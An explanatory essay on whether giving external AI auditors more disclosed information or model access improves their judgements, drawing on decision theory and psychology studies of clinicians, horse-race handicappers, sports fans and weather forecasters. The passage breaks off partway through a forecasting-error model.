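# Whether more disclosed information improves or degrades external auditors' judgements

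## What the question asks and how an answer is measured

External auditors examine AI systems and the companies that develop them from outside, and report a judgement that others can rely on. For example, a city may want to know whether a hiring tool disadvantages women, or an insurer whether a chatbot's safeguards work as its developer claims. Auditors usually ask for more information than developers wish to give, because developers worry about trade secrets and their users' privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the belief that more information is better as a reasonable intuition that already underlies proposals for tiered access. Research on other kinds of experts gives some reason to doubt it. Testing the belief fairly requires a clear account of what information an auditor can receive and a way to tell better judgements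 from worse ones.

### From evidence to verdict

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures a property of the system or the company, such as how much a model helps a would-be hacker. In both cases the auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the claim or a standard, and writes a report that covers the scope of the work, the conclusion, the reasoning and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. In one of their sample conclusions, auditors who queried a system through a programming interface for three weeks found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The conclusion specifies the time and access because a longer or deeper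 examination might have produced a different result.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) describe how an auditor can use a statistical test to get from evidence to a verdict. One of their cases is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. An auditor can start by presuming that the tool treats two groups alike, collect its decisions, and calculate how often a fair tool would show so large a gap by chance. If the result is below a threshold set beforehand, the auditor rejects the presumption and concludes that the tool is biased. The threshold determines how many fair tools will fail by chance, while the choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor starts by presuming bias, the developer has to show otherwise. Once the threshold and presumption are set, the auditor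 can calculate how much evidence the audit needs.

Much of the evidence in work on advanced systems, such as meeting minutes and staff interviews, can't be converted into an error rate by a formula. The verdict then depends on how the auditor weighs the material.

Cen and Alur use "external" only for auditors hired by the audited organisation, and call regulators, journalists and other outsiders "third-party" auditors. The broader sense of "external" covers both groups and suits a question about judgement.

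### Disclosure, access and the colours of the box

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material that a company might open to an auditor. Some concern the model itself, which the auditor may query, try without its safeguards, train further or study internally. Others are technical documents, such as training records, system logs and accounts of how the company used its computing hardware. A third group concerns the company's people and includes board minutes, approval emails, signed statements by management, interviews and a seat at internal meetings.

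How an item reaches the auditor matters as much as its type. Disclosure is information that the audited party selects and hands over, such as a signed statement by management. Access is the auditor's ability to query, inspect or request what they choose, for example by writing and running their own test questions. A log can be either, depending on whether the company picked an extract or the auditor searched the whole log.

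Many arrangements fall in between. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe that, without legal precedents or standards, auditors mostly get data on the audited organisation's terms. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, and gave the auditor either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor only had to estimate how differently the model treated different groups, which is about the simplest task in such audits. Even so, stripping down and anonymising the individual records could raise the error sharply. A company can therefore appear to grant generous access while giving the auditor data too poor for the audit.

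The usual names for levels of access to the model itself come from software testing. Explaining them requires a few machine-learning terms. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour. Its activations are the values it computes internally while processing a particular input. Gradients measure how the output would shift if the weights changed slightly, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels as follows, and adds its own category for material outside the model.

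| Type of access | What the auditor can reach | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's own design, and the outputs | Run test sets; attack the system by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Use those probabilities to steer attacks |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Attack with gradients; study internal mechanisms; draw out dormant capabilities |
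| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Check methods and data; aim further tests better |

Authors define the categories of access differently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before an answer, as grey-box material. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow it under black-box access. Brundage and colleagues place training data under white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it under outside-the-box access. Two audit reports with the same label may therefore rest on different evidence. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by grading access on a scale, from the output alone, through the raw scores behind it, to successive internal layers.

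Charnock and colleagues also distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the work. An auditor can have plenty of one and very little of another.

### Three ways to score a judgement

Accuracy is how closely judgements match the truth. Consistency is how closely judgements of the same evidence agree, whether they come from one judge or two. Brundage and colleagues call agreement between auditors inter-rater reliability. The opposite of consistency is noise, unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. Someone who claims to be 90 per cent sure but is right 70 per cent of the time is overconfident.

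In this invented example, the more consistent of two auditors is the less accurate. Both judge the same ten systems, four of which have a hidden fault, and judge them again weeks later without their earlier notes. Auditor A passes every system both times. Auditor B misjudges two systems in the first round and two different ones in the second.

| Invented example | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
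| Right verdicts, first round | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right verdicts, second round | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Same verdict both times | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Confidence stated for each verdict | 95% | 80% |

Auditor A is perfectly consistent but wrong about every faulty system. A is also badly overconfident, with 95 per cent confidence and only 60 per cent of verdicts correct. If A had claimed 60 per cent confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the audit would have been just as useless because it would still have missed all four faults. Auditor B is more accurate and well calibrated but changes its verdict on four systems out of ten. A developer whose product passed in March and failed in April would find that hard to accept.

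The measures constrain one another. When B gives opposite verdicts on the same system, one must be wrong, so inconsistency limits accuracy. Research on weather forecasters has expressed this relationship as an equation. A count of right answers also doesn't show the type of error. A's mistakes are all false negatives, meaning undetected faults. An auditor who failed four sound systems would have the same score but cause a different kind of harm.

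Measuring accuracy and calibration requires knowing the truth, which nobody may know for years in a real audit. Experimenters avoid this problem by creating cases where they know the truth. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, trained small models whose bias they could calculate exactly, then scored simulated auditors against it. Consistency can be measured without knowing the truth, by giving two auditors the same file and comparing their answers, provided that both apply the same criterion. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Its developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both sides had the same data but used different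 definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

### Why free information should not hurt an ideal reasoner

Decision theory formalizes the intuition that more information is better. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to do worse by getting free information before making a choice. Neth gives an example in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win. A bet on either pays one dollar if the horse wins and loses two dollars if it doesn't. Betting now has an expected value of minus 50 cents, so it is better not to bet. But A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, and B has the same chance in sunshine. A person who sees an accurate weather report first can bet on the likelier horse and expect to gain 25 cents.

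For the general case, let f stand for an action, E for a possible answer to the question, and p(E) for the probability that the person now gives to that answer. U(f) is the expected value of the action on present beliefs, and U(f | E) its expected value after learning E. Good's inequality is

Σ p(E) · max U(f | E) ≥ max U(f)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and each maximum over all available actions. The proof is short. Take the action that looks best now. After any answer the person can still choose it, so the best choice at that point is worth at least as much. Averaged over all the answers, the value of that original action comes to exactly what it was at the start. Learning can therefore only add to the total, and it does add something whenever a possible answer would change the choice. The promise concerns expectations: a true report may still mislead on the day.

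David Blackwell had reached a related result in the early 1950s. If one source of evidence is a copy of another with noise added, every decision maker can do at least as well with the original, whatever the stakes. The same logic applies to judgements as well as bets. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) contains a proof that any decision problem is equivalent to one in which a person states a probability and is scored by a rule that rewards honest statements most. So for an ideal auditor, free information cannot lower the expected score of a stated probability, which reflects both accuracy and calibration.

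Demanding conditions must hold to guarantee that extra information won't lower a person's expected result. The information must be true and take no resources to obtain, store or process. The person's aims and options must stay the same after learning. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also requires that actions not alter the probabilities of the facts, that the person later act as planned, and that the initial probabilities obey the standard rules even over infinitely many possibilities. In games against an opponent, actions can alter the probabilities of the facts, and extra information can then lower the expected result. An audit comes close to such a game when the developer can watch the tests and adjust the system to pass them.

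Whether more information helps also depends on how precise a person's probabilities are. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone whose uncertainty is a set of probabilities, such as "between 10 and 40 per cent", may do better to ignore relevant information. Few auditors could honestly give an estimate more precise than such a range.

Good's proof requires certainty that one will revise one's beliefs correctly. Neth's own objection is that a rational person should not be certain of this. His horse race can be extended to show the effect of this uncertainty. Suppose the bettor might react to the weather report exactly backwards. A backwards bet has an expected value of minus 1.25 dollars, so the report is no longer worth hearing once the chance of that reaction exceeds one in six.

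Neth also notes, as Good himself did in 1974, that the argument does not extend to deciding whether someone else should learn more. Legislators and developers make that kind of decision when they settle what an auditor will see. They may have good reason to doubt how the auditor will use the material, and the theorem does not remove that doubt.

### How more information can do harm

If extra information predictably makes an auditor's judgement worse, at least one of these conditions has failed. Five kinds of failure seem likely in practice, and researchers have looked for them among forecasters, accountants, plant operators and others.

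Information overload is the decline in the quality of judgements when there is more information than the judge can process. Neth grants that nobody needs to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, and an auditor with thousands of pages of logs has much the same problem of limited attention. Overload may reduce consistency as well as accuracy, because two auditors who cannot read everything will probably read different parts.

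An auditor may read all the information and still weigh it wrongly. Information is diagnostic if it is more likely to appear when the suspected fault exists than when it does not. The correct way to use an item is to multiply the odds of a fault by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Irrelevant items have a ratio of one, so they should not change the odds, however many there are. People who do something closer to averaging the items will let the irrelevant ones weaken the effect of the relevant ones, an error psychologists call the dilution effect.

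An auditor's confidence can grow with the amount of material disclosed even when accuracy does not. If a second hundred pages repeat the first hundred, they add little evidence but may make the auditor much more confident. This worsens the auditor's calibration and also harms regulators and customers, who act on how sure the auditor sounds as well as on what the auditor concludes.

An interested party can also mislead an auditor by choosing what to disclose, even if every document is true. Neth points out that someone who hears a stranger's tip at the racetrack learns only what the stranger said, and nothing directly about the horses. An ideal auditor would likewise treat a flattering test result as evidence that the developer chose to show it, and would ask what an unfavourable result would have looked like and whether the developer would have disclosed it. Zaccour and colleagues warn that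 an organisation can release poor data and take credit for openness while hiding disparities. Access is a partial remedy because it lets the auditor choose where to look, but Casper and colleagues caution that a developer who knows the test cases can fix the answers to those cases without correcting the underlying flaw.

The most obvious drawback of more disclosure is the time it takes to review. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to examine Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a day spent on the developer's documents would have left one less day for testing.

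## Psychologists and horse-race handicappers given more facts

### A life story in four stages

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether people who learn more about a case judge it better or only feel surer of themselves. In his *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, 32 judges, ranging from clinical psychologists to people with much less experience, read the same case history in four parts. The parts covered successive periods in the life of a fairly normal person, according to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts. After each part the judges answered 25 five-option questions about the person's personality, for which Oskamp knew the right answers, and stated how confident they were.

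| Stage | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

Random guessing would give five right answers out of 25, or 20 per cent. The judges averaged six and a half after the first part and about seven after the last. Over the same period, their confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points. By the end they expected about 13 right answers, nearly twice the true number.

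The judges also changed fewer answers at each new stage, although about 18 of their 25 answers were still wrong at the end. They had probably formed a picture of the person early on, which then shaped how they read the later chapters. The CIA chapter describes the same habit among intelligence analysts, who typically form a picture first and then select the information that fits. People easily take in facts that agree with their existing view and tend to overlook or explain away the rest.

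A fall in changed answers doesn't prove this by itself. A careful reader would also revise less as the file grew, because each new chapter would be a smaller share of the evidence, and the later chapters may have had little bearing on the questions. But a careful reader whose answers had settled for good reasons should have been right more often, and one who found the new chapters unhelpful should not have become more confident. Anyone who measured only how often answers changed would have thought the judges were improving.

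### Eight handicappers and 88 variables

*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) described an experiment in which experts chose their own information, whereas Oskamp had decided what his judges read. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute who was studying information overload, told an audience of investment researchers that horse racing was a convenient place to look for it. Handicappers predict races from charts of each horse's past performances, much as investment analysts work from company figures.

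Big Al (2020), in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, reproduces a long passage of the talk. Slovic chose eight handicappers for their expertise and showed each a list of 88 variables from the charts. Each picked the five he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. According to the CIA chapter, the variables included the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the days since the last race. The handicappers then received real data on 40 past races, with the horses' identities removed, and predicted the top five finishers in order. They did this four times for each race, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 variables, and rated their confidence each time from 0 to 100 per cent.

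The eight handicappers' average accuracy was the same with 40 variables as with five. Slovic warned that this average was somewhat misleading, because three handicappers got worse with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. Their confidence had matched their accuracy well with five variables, so the additional information made them overconfident.

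Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. He compared the two rankings by how often the handicappers changed their choice of winner, how many of the five ranks changed, and how far the horses moved in total. To see why he needed more than one measure, suppose a handicapper first ranks five horses A, B, C, D, E.

| Second ranking | New winner? | Ranks that changed | Total places moved |
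|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| E, B, C, D, A | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| A, C, B, E, D | No | 4 | 4 |

The first two cases have the same number of changed winners and changed ranks, but in the second the favourite dropped to last place. In the third, the handicapper changed most of the ranks but kept the same winner, the choice that matters most to a bettor. Slovic found considerable inconsistency on all three measures, and it increased on each as handicappers received more information. The additional variables therefore made the rankings noisier, which limits how accurate a judge can be.

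The handicappers' accuracy may have stayed flat even if they used the extra information well. Each handicapper first chose the five variables he considered most useful. If those five contained most of the useful information in the charts, even perfect use of the other 35 would have improved his accuracy only slightly.

That doesn't account for the rise in confidence or the fall in consistency, but research on how experts combine evidence may. The CIA chapter describes a study in which stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed factors such as earnings growth and dividend yield. Researchers can compare such explanations with a statistical model fitted to each analyst's predictions. In at least eight studies of this kind, the model matched the experts' decisions better than their own explanations did. Experts thought they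 were using many factors when a few accounted for most of their judgements. A handicapper with 40 variables might likewise rely on a handful of them, and on a different handful the second time, so his rankings would shift even though he felt that 40 facts supported his choice.

In AI auditing terms, Slovic's handicappers had something closer to access than to disclosure, because they chose what information they saw. Even so, their confidence did not stay in line with their accuracy. However, they could not run new tests, which is the main reason auditors want access.

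### Football statistics and basketball teams

Later experimenters turned to team sports, where knowledgeable people are easy to find and every prediction has a clear answer. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies. In one, people who knew college football well predicted the results of games without seeing the teams' names (recounted in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). They received facts about each game in blocks of six cues, so the experimenters could track accuracy and confidence as the information increased.

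Confidence rose more than accuracy, leaving a substantial gap. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for limits on their ability to use additional information. Someone who can weigh only a few statistics at once gains little from another six, but may feel as sure as if they had used them all. The cues in these studies were relevant to the judgement, so useless facts can't fully explain overconfidence.

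Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, found that an extra fact could make predictions worse. In four experiments, participants predicted professional basketball games from one season. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half the participants also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, and they believed it helped them. But accuracy fell because people who knew the names relied less on the statistics, partly because they backed familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less and still believed that the knowledge had helped.

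Good's theorem requires people to handle new evidence correctly, and these participants did not. The experiments had a cleaner design than Oskamp's or Slovic's because different people predicted with and without the names. The increase in confidence therefore can't have come from looking at the same game several times.

People may also neglect good evidence even when they receive no new facts. In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, a dissertation on sports forecasts, people who first thought about the details of a game gave less weight to the information that predicted the winner. The author ruled out inattention and fatigue as causes. More likely, the details were still fresh in memory and influenced the forecast, although they were of little use for picking a winner. An auditor who must comment on dozens of minor points before reaching an overall verdict could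 be affected in the same way.

Overconfidence can lose people money even when additional information improves their predictions. The Foster School of Business's *Betting on Knowledge* describes research by Darren Bernard and three co-authors on the Beyer Speed Figure, a number that the *Daily Racing Form* began printing for each horse in the early 1990s. The figure helped predict winners, but every bettor had it. In this kind of betting, the house keeps a fixed share of all the money staked, so a bettor profits only by predicting better than the rest. Bettors staked more after the figure appeared and therefore lost more.

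To find out why, the researchers ran a trivia quiz, removing two wrong answers from each question but paying only those who did better than average. Participants bet more, although the help gave them no advantage over one another. At the racetrack, the effect was concentrated at weekends, when casual bettors came, and it faded after about two years. Bernard thinks it faded because people noticed their losses. They had overrated themselves relative to other bettors, which is different from overrating a given horse's chance of winning.

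### How far the early results can be trusted

Oskamp's task was so hard that even at their best his judges were right only 28 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments in which people who had studied sample cases without seeing the correct answers tended to state about 65 per cent confidence, regardless of the task or their ability at it. Part of any gap between confidence and accuracy may therefore come from the difficulty of the questions. But difficulty can't easily explain why Oskamp's gap more than tripled, because the questions stayed the same.

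Oskamp's judges and Slovic's handicappers assessed the same cases four times, with more information each time. They may have become more confident simply because the cases had grown familiar. Separating the effect of repetition from that of added information would require a second group that judged the same cases four times but received nothing new.

Slovic's evidence is also thin. He described the study in a conference talk while it was still under way, and the CIA chapter cites it as an unpublished manuscript. With only eight handicappers, a split of three worse, two better and three unchanged is compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss. The evidence that confidence rose is stronger. If each handicapper's confidence had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight becoming more confident would have been 1 in 256.

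A larger body of research has tested whether more confident clinicians are right more often. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, in which 1,485 clinicians judged matters such as diagnoses and the risk of violence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24), where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. Miller and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy better than earlier scholars had assumed. They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

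Even so, a correlation of 0.15 means that differences in confidence account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so a clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right. The correlation also doesn't measure overconfidence, since it would stay the same if every clinician added 20 points to an honest estimate. Miller and colleagues therefore don't contradict Oskamp, whose experiment predates the studies they combined. They also found that confidence tracked accuracy least well when clinicians made repeated judgements, as Oskamp's participants did.

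### When more information does improve judgement

Fischhoff and Slovic set out to show that a small amount of useless study would make people falsely confident. They showed participants a few sample cases, gave only one of two groups the correct answers, and then tested both groups on new cases. The tasks were to tell European from American handwriting, malignant from benign ulcers, rising from falling stocks, winning from losing horses, and European from Asian children's drawings. Each group had 22 to 47 people.

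| Task (accuracy by guessing) | Accuracy without answers | Confidence without answers | Accuracy with answers | Confidence with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (50%) | 53.3% | 64.5% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| Ulcers (50%) | 58.5% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 70.2% |
| Stocks (50%) | 44.0% | 67.1% | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| Horses (33%) | 39.1% | 65.1% | 41.5% | 60.3% |
| Drawings (50%) | 52.3% | 67.7% | 54.1% | 66.7% |

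To the experimenters' surprise, people learned to recognise the handwriting in five minutes from ten solved examples. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy rose more, so their overconfidence disappeared. The same happened with the ulcers, although those were artificial cases with signs that pointed clearly to one diagnosis. For stocks, horses and drawings, people learned almost nothing from the answers, and both groups were overconfident. The horse-racing group had 26 facts about each of three horses and did only slightly better than chance.

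Unlike another chapter of a case history, a solved example can teach people which facts matter. The CIA chapter makes a similar distinction. Most of what analysts receive is more detail on factors they have already considered, or facts about factors that have little influence on the outcome. This makes a conclusion seem well supported but hardly improves it. Conclusions do improve when analysts get more accurate values for the important factors or better understand which factors are important.

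Whether more information helps depends on the question. In the CIA chapter's example, analysts largely agree on how to judge whether a military division is ready for combat, so accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. Political forecasts are different because analysts disagree about which facts matter and how to combine them. An auditor checking a developer's figure for the computing power used in training has a task like the military one and will probably gain from fuller records. Deciding whether a company's managers take safety seriously is more like political forecasting.

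Collecting more information does not reliably improve or worsen judgement either. The CIA chapter cites research on medical diagnosis in which thoroughness had little relationship to accuracy. Medical students who said they concentrated on collecting information thoroughly were less accurate than average, and the researchers thought stating a hypothesis early made the search more efficient. This conflicts somewhat with Oskamp's results, because an early hypothesis can also become a fixed opinion. Stating one early probably helps only if the person then looks for facts that could disprove it.

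By contrast, in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, people who collected more information made better predictions. They also tended to score highly for open-minded thinking, and the benefit depended on the information being predictive. Both results compare different kinds of people, so neither shows how giving the same person more information would affect their predictions.

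The form of the answer also seems to matter. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people to give a low and a high value for an unknown quantity, so that the truth would fall between them nine times in ten. As in earlier studies, the ranges were too narrow, a sign of overconfidence. But as people received more information, they widened their ranges and became less overconfident, and their predictions became more accurate. With less information, they had made more extreme estimates and felt more certain of them. Perhaps they realised from the extra facts how many things could affect the outcome. In Oskamp's experiment, the judges had to pick one answer and say how sure they were of it, which may have encouraged them to look for support for that answer.

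The largest set of contrary evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions about world events over three years. Forecasters could update their answers as news came in. Their accuracy and confidence increased over time at about the same rate, and they were overconfident by an average of only 3 percentage points. Forecasters who had received training and worked in teams were overconfident by 1 point.

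Moore and colleagues had designed their part of the tournament to produce good forecasts, so their results show what is possible under favourable conditions more than what people do by default. New information was also more likely to help with their questions than with Oskamp's, because news about an approaching event often settles part of the uncertainty, while another chapter of a life story may leave a personality question as hard as before. The forecasters also found out whether they had been right, which many auditors never do if a fault stays hidden. Training would be easier to copy than this feedback, since one hour of it halved forecasters' overconfidence over the following year.

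## Weather forecasters given better information

Unlike Oskamp's judges, weather forecasters make the same kinds of forecast every day and soon learn whether they were right. If extra information harms even their judgements, it is a greater concern for auditors who rarely get such feedback.

Stewart, Heideman and colleagues (1992), in *Effects of improved information on the components of skill in weather forecasting*, studied how better information affects the separate parts of a forecaster's skill. Grantome, a database of research grants, summarises what appears to be the plan for this work. The plan had two experiments, mainly with working forecasters. One would compare the accuracy of forecasts made with limited and with full information. The other would give different forecasters the same limited information and check how consistently they used it. The applicants noted that meteorologists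 were reputed to be the best real-world judges of probability, but that nobody had thoroughly studied how they reason from incomplete information.

A follow-up project at the State University of New York at Albany, funded by the National Science Foundation (1991), started from the premise that forecasters use additional information less well than people expect, and that the gap widens as the information grows in amount and complexity. The applicants wanted to know whether the problem occurs when forecasters acquire information, for example by reading a radar image, or when they combine their readings into a forecast. They also planned to test whether automating these steps would make forecasts more reliable.

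Forecasts could become more accurate with every new source of data and still fall further behind what an ideal user of the same data would achieve, so a widening gap doesn't mean that forecasts are getting worse. To tell whether they are, researchers have to measure the accuracy that the information makes possible separately from the accuracy that the forecaster achieves.

### The lens model

Thomas Stewart, who led the 1992 study, has spent much of his career making such measurements. His methods come from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, according to the University at Albany's *Thomas R. Stewart* page. The model is named for the idea that a judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to view it through cues, as if through a lens.

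To apply the model, researchers collect many cases and record the cues, the judgement and the true outcome for each. They then fit two weighted sums of the cues. One predicts the outcome as well as possible, and the other reproduces the judge's own answers as closely as possible. The lens model equation connects the two:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term is a correlation, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

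| Term | What it correlates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| r | Judgements and outcomes | Accuracy |
| Re | Outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them | How predictable the outcome is from the cues |
| Rs | Judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them | How closely the judge sticks to one weighting of the cues |
| G | The two weighted sums | How well the judge's weighting matches the right one |
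| C | The parts of outcomes and judgements that the sums leave unexplained | Whether the judge picks up something real that the sums miss |

Suppose an auditor rates many AI systems for risk, weights the cues correctly (G = 1) and picks up nothing beyond the weighted sum (C = 0). The second term of the equation is then zero, so accuracy equals Re times Rs. If the developers disclose more cues, the outcome becomes more predictable, but the auditor has more cues to combine and applies the weights less consistently.

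| Invented example | Re | Rs | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| More cues, auditor less consistent | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| More cues, auditor as consistent as before | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The new cues were useful, and a consistent auditor would have gained from them, but this auditor did slightly worse than before. The break-even point is an Rs of about 0.88, below which the extra cues hurt. Something similar may have happened to Slovic's handicappers, whose rankings became less consistent as they received more variables.

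Agreement between auditors would fall further than accuracy. If two auditors use the same weights and their errors in applying them are unrelated, the correlation between their ratings is Rs squared. In the example, this correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.72, while accuracy falls by 0.03. A regulator comparing the two auditors' reports would notice the increased disagreement long before anyone could detect the loss of accuracy.

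### What the consistency term leaves out

Rs measures how well a weighted sum can imitate the judge, though it is often treated as a measure of consistency. A judge who follows a different kind of rule will score badly, even if they follow it perfectly. Suppose an auditor always fails systems that have both a dangerous capability and weak safeguards, and passes all others. Each of these two features occurs in half of all systems, independently of the other. No weighted sum can reproduce this rule exactly, so the auditor's Rs is only 0.82, lower than that of the unsteady auditor in the table.

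If real harm also requires both conditions, Re is 0.82 too, G and C are both 1, and the equation gives a perfect accuracy of 1. C here reflects the auditor's grasp of how the two conditions combine, so setting it to zero, as in the worked example, rules out a skill that good auditors may well have.

Rs can also overstate a judge's consistency. A weighted sum of 40 cues has so many adjustable weights that, with only 50 cases, it would fit even random ratings with an Rs of around 0.9. If a researcher added cues without adding cases, Rs could rise while the judge became more erratic. Having the judge assess some cases twice, as Slovic did, measures consistency more directly.

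Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, divide the problem more finely. They keep the predictability of the environment and the match between environment and forecaster, and add the fidelity of the information system, which is roughly how accurately the available data represent real conditions. They also split reliability into how consistently a forecaster reads data such as a radar image and how consistently the forecaster combines those readings into a forecast. The last two components are forms of bias, which a correlation cannot detect. For example, forecasts that are always five degrees too warm still correlate perfectly with the true temperature.

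The split in reliability suggests different remedies. If two auditors extract different facts from the same log, a clearer log or an agreed way of searching it should help. If they extract the same facts and still disagree, a clearer log will change little, and they need a rule for combining the facts.

In a 2001 handbook chapter, *Improving reliability of judgmental forecasts*, Stewart recommended limiting forecasters to a small number of really important cues and presenting information so that the relevant parts stand out. He also recommended combining the cues mechanically, averaging several people's forecasts and asking forecasters to justify their answers.

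The advice to use few cues makes sense if someone can tell in advance which ones are important. Forecasters can learn this from years of records that pair data with the weather that followed. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar fault has no such record, and a developer who trims the file to help the auditor may remove the one item that mattered. Reducing how much the auditor has to weigh at once is less risky than restricting what the auditor can obtain.

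### When plenty of information does no harm

Other weather forecasters coped well with a lot of information. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation in *The importance of the task in analyzing expert judgment*. Unlike many studies of experts, theirs found that the forecasts were highly accurate and that the forecasters largely agreed. The forecasters did better than an operational forecasting model and about as well as a linear model.

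As the title suggests, the explanation lies largely in the task. Tomorrow's temperature is fairly predictable from today's data, so Re is high. The season, today's temperature and the output of a computer model also usually support similar forecasts, so two people who rely on different cues will still arrive at similar numbers, and giving one cue slightly too much weight has little effect on accuracy. The linear model's strong performance suggests that forecasters seldom needed to work out complicated interactions between the cues.

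Temperature forecasters also benefit from feedback. They learn the actual temperature within a day or so and can compare it directly with their forecast, hundreds of times a year. This reveals errors in both directions, so a forecaster who relies too heavily on a new data source has a good chance of noticing and correcting the mistake.

Some audit tasks resemble weather forecasting. An auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests can run the test repeatedly and see the result at once. Records of chip purchases, electricity use and running time should all give similar estimates of the computing power used in training, and it is useful to know if one estimate differs from the rest.

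Unlike temperature forecasters, auditors searching for a rare or hidden fault can't count on learning from experience which extra documents to ignore. The evidence may conflict, as when thousands of test results are reassuring but one transcript is odd. Auditors get slow feedback on missed faults, or none, and because the system may change after the audit, a later failure doesn't prove that the original verdict was wrong.

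### Noise among the best political forecasters

Political forecasting lies between these extremes, with messy evidence but clear outcomes. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) examined why some people forecast better than others, using data from the intelligence-sponsored tournament that Moore and colleagues had studied. They divided error into bias (judgements that are systematically too high or too low), missing information, and noise.

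They illustrate the difference with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster states the probability of two heads. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss should say 50 per cent after heads and zero after tails. Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't realise that one of them isn't part of the game, and so always says 100 per cent or zero. The table compares them by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

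| What the forecaster hears | Stated probability of two heads | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0.19 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| The first toss and an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The unrelated toss doubles the error and leaves the forecaster less accurate than someone who heard nothing. The forecasts remain unbiased, because they still average 25 per cent, the correct figure, but the toss makes them vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

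The full model treats a world event as the result of many signals. Let Z* be the sum of all the relevant signals, scaled to have a variance of 1, so that the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster works from a personal version, Z. The three components are then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

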